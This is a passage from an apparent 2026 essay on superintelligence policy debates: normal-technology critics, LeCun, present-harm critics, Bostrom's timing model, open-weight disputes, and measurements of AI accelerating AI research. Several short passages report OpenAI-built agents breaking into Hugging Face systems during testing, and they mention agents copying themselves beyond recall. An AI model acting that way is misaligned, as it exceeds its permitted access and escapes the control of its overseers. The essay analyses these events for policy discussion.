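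Narayanan and Kapoor are much more doubtful about loss of control. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and better measurements resolved the question. They therefore want governments to pay for evidence before restricting anyone.

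They would also reject the cost-benefit rule for deciding when preparation is worthwhile, p × f × L > C. Insurers can estimate p, the chance of an accident, from millions of past car journeys, but nobody has a similar record for AI catastrophes, and personal estimates of p can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

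But a policymaker who refuses to estimate p still has to decide, and doing nothing is also a bet. Expert opinion doesn't always vary so widely either. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the world needs a plan in either case. If one in four such outcomes ended in disaster without preparation, Erdil's figure would imply a 5% chance of disaster, which was the break-even point for preparing in the earlier example with f at a fifth.

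Some policies would help if AI is a normal technology but do damage if it becomes a dangerous superintelligence. For example, releasing open-weight models spreads power and helps defenders in the first case, but makes the AI harder to contain in the second. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend cautiously going ahead with such policies while preparing to change course if AI's trajectory changes. That is sensible, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

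### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun's objection is technical. He helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and worked at Meta until late 2025, when he left to co-found AMI Labs. According to NYU's (2026) summary of his January interview with The New York Times, he warned that the industry is heading for a "dead end" because it relies so heavily on large language models.

People associate fluent language with intelligence, and LeCun thinks this misleads them. In April he told an audience that AI systems that produce fluent language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Text is unusually tidy data because it uses a limited set of symbols and people have already decided what was worth writing down. A camera, by contrast, produces an enormous stream of numbers, most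 of them irrelevant, and a robot has to work out which ones matter for what happens next. LeCun wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to reason and plan.

He has also argued, since at least 2023, that errors build up when a model produces an answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then an answer with n pieces is correct with probability

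P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 500 pieces has less than a 1% chance. The chance of success should therefore fall quickly to almost zero as tasks get longer.

The formula assumes that a model never notices or repairs a mistake, and newer models often do both. Mathematicians can go further by having the model write in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A wrong step then delays the proof but doesn't ruin it. Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean, so the proof was no less trustworthy for being very long.

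LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. At the RAISE Summit in the summer, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). He pointed out that there were still no domestic robots and no level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could. He described the whole era of language models as a detour, even though OpenAI's model had by then disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. He spoke before the November proofs.

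The gap may be narrowing. Import AI (2026) describes ENPIRE, an Nvidia project in which AI agents improve the programs that control real robots, although adding more robots created new bottlenecks. An AI might not need to understand a video stream itself if it can build another program that does. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, which would test LeCun's view fairly directly.

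Even if LeCun is right that language models will never match a ten-year-old in the physical world, that might not reassure someone worried about the next few years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked entirely in software, where language models are strongest. Language models might also help researchers discover the different method he thinks is necessary. LeCun is trying to build more intelligent machines himself, so his argument is about which method will work. It is a good reason not to write rules that apply only to language models, and some reason to expect more time, but he gives no reason to think that a better method must be decades away.

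### Attention to harms that already exist

Gebru, Bender and their colleagues object to the subject of the conversation. The 2023 pause letter cited their earlier paper on language models, *Stochastic Parrots*, and they replied within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the letter ignored three harms that were already happening:

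- companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make their products
- a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and pollutes the supply of information
- a few people gaining more and more power, which worsens inequality

The critics connected the letter's priorities with longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral goals. They also thought that language about "powerful digital minds" helps companies avoid responsibility, because people who think of an AI as an agent with its own intentions may blame the AI instead of the company that built it.

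Margaret Mitchell, one of the four authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also complained that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". That was a fair criticism, because the letter asked for a moratorium on such systems.

The group did want regulation. Companies would have to label synthetic media, document their training data and the design of their models, and answer for what their products do. Workers, artists, immigrants and others affected by AI would have a say. The group acknowledged that some of this overlaps with the letter, which also asked for watermarking and liability.

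Two of their claims need separating. One is that present harms deserve action, and hardly anyone in this debate denies it. A review in the legal journal Jotwell makes the point that even Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against deepfakes, misinformation or the loss of jobs. (Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy far more important than catastrophic risks if AI is normal.)

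The critics' other claim is that attention to superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. This is plausible, since legislators have limited time, but it needs evidence. The EU is already enforcing its duties on developers of general-purpose models but has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which fits this claim. However, pressure to reduce the burden on businesses is a more likely cause of the delay than fear of superintelligence.

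Critics have continued to make this objection. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote in September that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI, which he thinks happens about once a year. He also quoted President Trump telling the UN that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. The quotation supports his complaint about language, because the term researchers use to urge caution can also persuade a president to race. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that even "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. The term covers chess programs, protein models and chatbots, and she traces it to a 1955 funding proposal that needed an appealing label. Audrey Watters, a writer on education, also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), the published version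 of a November talk.

The reply called powerful digital minds "imaginary" and accused the letter of inflating what automated systems could do. Those claims have held up poorly since 2023. By 2026, AI systems were proving famous theorems and breaking into companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she signed the reply. The reply's argument about accountability has held up much better. OpenAI built and tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and describing the attack as the work of an alien mind makes it easier to forget that OpenAI was responsible for containing them. The attack was also a present harm, so the distinction between real and hypothetical harms no longer separates the two sides very well.

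### The Collingridge dilemma and the 2023 pause

The dilemma that made Amodei wary of early binding rules comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. Early on, people know too little to steer a technology well, and later, businesses, jobs and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A city could have easily limited cars in 1900, for example, but few people could have foreseen suburbs and smog. By the time everyone could see the problem, people had built their lives around driving.

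The first half of the dilemma seems to apply strongly to AI. Import AI relays legal scholar Matthew Tokson's point that people have a very poor record of predicting how technologies will develop. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) gives a small example. Legislators in Utah and Washington wanted companion chatbots to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they were using a chatbot. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and they may teach people to ignore notifications that matter.

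Amodei makes a version of the same point when he says that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too primitive to teach researchers much. In Collingridge's terms, developers in 2023 could still have slowed down but knew too little to benefit, and by 2026 they know enough for slowing down to be worthwhile.

He is probably right about alignment research. But the signers of the 2023 letter also wanted to use the pause to create regulators, auditors and a system for tracking computing power, none of which required a model that could deceive people. The better criticism of their plan is that six months was much too short to build such institutions. Waiting until the models are informative also gives investors, customers and governments time to become dependent on faster progress, which is the other half of the dilemma.

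How serious that other half is depends partly on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations will take decades to rebuild themselves around AI. If they are, people will have plenty of time to change how they use it in places like offices and hospitals. But within days, it could become impossible to recall a published open-weight model or remove an agent that has copied itself onto other computers.

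### Rules that don't require predicting the technology

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than waiting. Frazier suggests sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it, along with a duty to collect data on whether the law works. These measures would help with a bad rule about chatbot notifications, but less with a danger that appears only once.

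Another reply is to regulate what companies do instead of what their systems will be like. A legislator doesn't have to know how AI will fail in 2028 to require companies to report failures. Some process rules do require more foresight than others, however, and Kapoor and Narayanan's support falls as they become more restrictive:

| Rule | What officials need to know in advance | The normal-technology view |
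|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Very little | Supports it |
| Report serious incidents | Roughly what counts as serious | Supports it |
| Disclose safety practices, allow audits | Which developers to include | Supports it |
| Test before release | Which dangers to test for | Accepts voluntary testing that gives defenders time |
| Power to block a release | How much risk is too much | Wants a strong justification |
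| Licences to build, or limits on open-weight models | Which capabilities are too dangerous to spread | Opposes them |

The first three rows are what Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies, which are useful whatever AI turns out to be. Amodei's embedded evaluators would also qualify, since their first job is to observe and report. These policies are a large area of agreement between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who find the concept incoherent. Yet in May, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

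Some critics would consider the power to block a release closer to an "extraordinary" intervention. They judge an intervention by whether it acts on expected instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. A law of the kind Amodei wants could meet the first two criteria, since it could stop a company from releasing a tool because a criminal might misuse it. It wouldn't meet the third if Congress passed it in the ordinary way. After the 2026 break-ins, the second criterion also applies less well to loss of control, where the company that built the system is responsible.

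Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice to change course may eventually require the power to stop a release. If incident reports showed that self-improvement had produced the discontinuity Narayanan allows for, a regulator without that power would have to ask a legislature for it, and the EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforcement. Congress could grant the power in advance, with the kind of trigger that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed. Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that officials would be tempted to use it too early, so the trigger would have to require evidence clear enough to prevent early use.

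## Why critics think restraint would do harm

Much of Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun's case against urgency depends on superintelligence not arriving soon. Other critics expect it soon and still oppose holding it back. Some point to the people who would die waiting for better medicine and the economic growth that everyone else would miss. Others, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, fear that restraint would leave control over AI with a few companies and governments.

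### The price of a year

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would put an end to those deaths, but could also go wrong and kill everybody. A year's delay then costs 0.75% of the people now living, while the safety work done in that year lowers the chance of losing all of them. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if

d > s × 0.75

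where d is the number of percentage points by which the year reduces the risk of catastrophe, and s is the share of deaths that superintelligence would prevent. If it would prevent them all, the year has to cut the risk by more than 0.75 points, for example from 10% to below 9.25%.

A year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, which is easy if the risk is large and impossible if it is small. If the risk is 10%, the work done that year has to remove about a thirteenth of it. If the risk is 1%, the work has to remove three quarters, and below 0.75% even perfect safety wouldn't justify the wait. The waiting periods that Dario Amodei wants Congress to require might add up to a year and a half at most, if six more generations of models remain. They would have to reduce the risk by about 1.1 points, which anyone who shares his worries will probably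 consider a small amount.

Superintelligence might also prevent far fewer deaths, because ageing could be very hard to stop and many people already die of diseases doctors can cure. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points. A slow rollout makes less difference than one might expect, because even if hospitals took ten years to adopt the new treatments, a year's delay would still push the whole schedule back by a year.

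Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Extinction would prevent all future people from being born, while a year's delay would mostly postpone their births. If we count 99 future people for every person alive today, the loss from extinction becomes 100 times as large and the loss from delay stays about the same.

| Share of deaths superintelligence would prevent | Threshold if only people now alive count | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 100 times as many lives |
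|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 points | 0.0075 points |
| A tenth | 0.075 points | 0.00075 points |

At thresholds this low, deaths from disease hardly matter, but other threats to humanity's survival do. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce most of those threats, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Suppose other technologies have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger. To lower the total risk of extinction, a year's delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, however many future people one counts.

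Lost growth can do as much harm as lost lives. If superintelligence made every year of life twice as good without lengthening it, someone with 40 years left could look forward to the equivalent of 80 years at today's standard. With a year's delay, she would lose one of those 80, or 1.25%, which is more than the 0.75% from deaths. If life became only 10% better, the loss would be about 0.2%.

### Bostrom's timing model

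The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the technology. He now argues in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), that people alive today should often accept a high risk to get superintelligence soon. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have on average about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life if

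(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. And because the alternative in this model is never, it is mainly an objection to a permanent ban, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Most people who want restraint are asking for a delay.

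Bostrom's second model is therefore more relevant. He assumes that the risk, p₀ today, falls by a constant fraction g each year as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, it gives these waits:

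| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long waits make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace or the initial risk is extreme. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. It can also be best to launch while the danger is still great. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

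Much of that impatience comes from one assumption. A death rate of 1/40 is 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years, when in fact most people now alive are fairly young and will die towards the end of their remaining years. This overstates what a short delay costs. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years, and the acceptable risk at launch drops from 19% to 6%. (Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.)

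Bostrom tests several other changes. Waits get longer if people care less about distant years, or if they value their 1,000th year less than their 50th. Waits get shorter if life after superintelligence is much better, or if policymakers give priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have the least to lose and can't wait long.

He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before using it at full scale. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system and get its help, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. But this assumes that a developer can stop after building a dangerous system. The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a pause before release may come too late.

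*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed even very long delays could be best for future generations if the delays made extinction less likely. In a preface to the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the analysis for future generations "might never get done". He also writes that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

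### Whether the benefits can wait

Supporters of restraint reply that people can have many of the benefits without superintelligence. This lowers s in the calculation, because only the deaths that existing AI and ordinary medicine can't prevent count against delay. If existing AI and ordinary medicine could prevent a third of all deaths, the threshold would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 points.

Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years instead of soon. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, but he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and most people die of age-related conditions. Supporters of restraint haven't shown that today's AI can do much about ageing, so it's unclear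 how many of the 60 million deaths it could prevent.

Supporters of restraint also point out that humanity can undo a delay but not a catastrophe. But a delay can't be undone for the 170,000 people who die each day. The calculation already treats a catastrophe as the loss of everyone, so supporters can't count the permanence of extinction again as a separate reason to wait. They can still argue that waiting lets people learn. Bostrom models this with safety tests that dangerous systems usually fail, and finds that the best policy is to launch early if the tests keep going well and to hold back if they don't. This favours a delay whose length depends on evidence over one with a fixed end.

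A delay may also be harder to end than its supporters assume. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials could likewise postpone superintelligence each time the date came round. A pause could also end badly if chips and algorithms improved in the meantime, because developers could then suddenly build something much more capable than before. Pacing reduces both risks compared with a pause or a ban, since development never stops.

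### Who would hold the power

During any delay, someone has to decide who may build and use advanced AI. Licensing rules that only rich companies can satisfy would protect those companies from competition. A government that stopped civilian work but exempted national security would end up with the best systems. Bostrom lists such an exemption among the ways a pause could backfire, because it would reduce democratic oversight and could make a coup easier. He also worries that enforcing a long pause would require a control apparatus strong enough to push the world toward totalitarianism.

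Zuckerberg based his case on this concern in a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). He assumes that superintelligence will exist and calls the defining question "who will have access to it" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). His answer is "personal superintelligence", an agent for each person that pursues that person's goals.

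He published a much longer version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. He argues that people want conflicting things, so any single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', and "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He would rather rely on a balance of power among many agents that have different owners and keep one another in check. For example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she could win cases she deserved to lose, but he thinks courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

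The example works because a court has a judge and gives both sides a turn to speak, whereas an attacker doesn't wait for the defence to prepare. Zuckerberg's best evidence is from cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. He notes that Hugging Face used widely available open models to repair its systems after the break-in. He offers much less on biological weapons. He proposes controlling dangerous materials and approving cures faster, and says companies should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but the first example could be a catastrophic pandemic.

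Using a powerful system is also different from controlling it. Someone whose agent runs on Meta's computers depends on Meta for access, prices and rules. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta can't see into, and has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. But he still controls the company, and having billions of customers depend on it would not obviously create a balance of power.

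His warning about secrecy is more persuasive. He thinks the greatest danger would come from leading companies training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, because no outside system could then check them. A law that blocked releases but ignored what companies do internally could cause this. Amodei's November proposal largely avoids the problem, since it also covers internal use and puts outside evaluators in the companies. Limiting the pace of frontier development might even spread power more evenly by giving smaller developers time to catch up. The objection about concentrated power is therefore much stronger against licences and limits on release than against pacing.

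### The July dispute over open-weight models

People can run open-weight models on their own machines, which directly addresses the problem of control. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to matching the best American systems. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones.

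Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signers, including OpenAI, which joined later. The signers argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They say that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", while open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards.

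Anthropic did not sign. In its answer of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless as a safety measure, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. Instead, he repeated his call for mandatory tests before release, which he wanted to cover both open and closed models.

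He disagreed with the signers about who benefits from openness. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while vaccinating the world would take years at best. Developers also find it very hard to put guardrails on an open-weight model or monitor its use, and they can't withdraw the weights once they have published them. (Some critics attribute Anthropic's stance to its business of selling closed models, but a commercial motive wouldn't make the point about withdrawal any less true.)

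The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggested. The signers' argument that outsiders should examine models also supports independent testing, and Amodei would allow harmless open models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes OpenAI's Sam Altman as trying to take both sides, because he supports open models but also wants tools for pacing AI development. These positions are compatible, since a government could slow the most advanced systems while developers freely published older ones.

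The real disagreement is about whether a model can be recalled after release. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harm appears works only while the model is on Meta's servers, where the company can change it or switch it off, and not once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. This is a strong reason to be slower to publish the weights of a very capable model than to offer access to it. The Next Web describes one alternative, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cyber models, but not their weights, so that they can fix security flaws.

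But the reply about recall doesn't address the question of power. Whoever can withdraw a model from everyone can also withdraw it from a competitor, a critic or a foreign hospital, and a company that vets its users decides who can use the model to defend themselves. Independent testing would take some of that discretion away from companies, but not from the government that appoints the testers. Recall also fails if somebody steals the weights, or if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, as Kimi K3's developers nearly did.

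### Meta's position since the summer

Meta itself has gone back and forth on open releases. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company had to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*), but in his August 2026 essay he promised to resume open releases. On 15 October Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters that can write software and carry out long tasks, and that runs on two desktop computers (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Meta gave the model additional safety training and says it met the company's own thresholds for release, but nobody can recall it now that it has been published.

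Five weeks later, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Wang thinks it is clear that AI models will be able to automate all of AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He opposes a "handover" of society to AI and rejects as lazy the view that superintelligence is inevitable. When the post caused alarm, he gave two examples of leadership: Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to serve customers rather than AI that improves itself.

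The delay is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he wrote that any policy slowing American releases by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He could answer that one company's choice is different from a rule for all of them, but Meta evidently thought some safety problems justified waiting several months.

Wang's second example has a bigger problem. Zuckerberg himself suggests that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same hardware. If its owner kept that gain private, the system would need only a share c of the world's computing power to outweigh everyone else, where

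100 × c > 1 − c

so c would have to be only about 1%. Reserving most computing power for customers wouldn't prevent this. A limit low enough to matter would require someone to check how every large developer uses its chips, and Zuckerberg's essay doesn't propose an inspector with that authority.

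## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Zuckerberg's hundredfold gain and Amodei's speed limit matter only if AI can speed up AI research. It probably has begun to do so at Anthropic, where outsiders have looked most closely. There is less evidence from other companies, and Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up. Even at Anthropic, nobody knows whether progress will keep getting faster.

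### How the feedback would work

Recursive self-improvement starts when researchers give AI models work such as writing training code or running experiments. Each better model then takes on more of that work. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a small example in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given a fairly vague prompt, independently carried out the later stage of training for a smaller model called Luna.

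Better AI adds research effort, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further advance takes more work. A simple model weighs these effects against each other. Let A be capability, measured for instance by how much compute a developer would have needed to build an equally good model with older methods. Then suppose

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where the growth rate is a percentage per year, λ measures the return on added research effort, and β measures how much harder each advance becomes. Whenever A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

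| λ−β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

When λ−β is 0.5, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, would have to end the acceleration. When λ−β is −0.5, progress slows down even though AI still does its own research, so recursive self-improvement doesn't necessarily produce an explosion of capability.

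The model assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people do some of it, their part limits the overall speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, human review of AI-written code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Computing power for experiments could be a tighter limit. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, and a thousand AI researchers full of ideas would still have to share the same chips. METR's Thomas Kwa discusses a rough formula for this, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026):

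research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same chips, ten times the labour makes research only about 3.5 times as fast, so progress can slow down rather than speed up. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.7, so that successive doublings take 12, 9.7 and 7.9 months. If compute for experiments stops growing, only labour increases as AI improves, λ falls to 0.55, and the doublings take 12, 13.3 and 14.8 months.

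Compute is still growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself raises research speed about 1.6-fold. But the formula may also overstate how much labour contributes, because it treats extra thinking as an unlimited substitute for chips. Some ideas can only be tested in a large training run, however much thinking goes into them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in June. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and that the typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, that multiple was over 45 by the third quarter, and Claude's share of the code was over 90% in September.

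More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Kwa tried to work out how much more it does mean. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI sped up nothing else, then 8 times the code makes a researcher roughly

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times as productive. Usually such an estimate depends heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking about results. But for mathematical reasons that dependence almost cancels out when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²), so at 8-fold the answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. Put into Greenblatt's formula, 2.8 gives research that is about 1.8 times as fast.

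Kwa's central estimate for researchers is lower, at about 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his method. Anthropic itself says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and it also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as code to chart how a project's tasks depend on one another.

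The cancellation doesn't hold with the newer figure. At 45 times the code, Kwa's equations give values from 3.7 to 12, depending on how well code substitutes for other work. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third, but no published measure of Anthropic's models sped up nearly as much, so lines of code are probably no longer a useful guide to research speed.

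Staff surveys are also weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this figure is very unlikely to be right if it means that AI is as useful as having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

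Anthropic's tests of particular research skills are more convincing. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But in these tests someone has already chosen the goal and how to score it, and making those choices is often the hard part of real research.

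To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with what the researcher did. It preferred the best model's answer 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its users. The increase is better evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though it still depends on Claude's assessment of the answers.

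In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The change is striking if the estimate is even roughly right, but a company could hand over the easiest quarter of its research without speeding up if the difficult parts were limiting its progress.

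*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI called it "effort", and an agent that spends three days on a failed idea counts as much as one that succeeds. Use also varied widely between researchers. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000.

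OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. More experiments should lead to more discoveries, unless researchers now run experiments they would once have ruled out with a little thought. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an AI researcher that chooses its own questions by March 2028.

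### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for faster progress comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

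METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

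These results call for caution because other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the tests mostly use tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

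METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80% are redacted, but Anthropic's private estimate was similar to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in a report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both organisations relied on Anthropic's data, so one estimate doesn't independently confirm the other.

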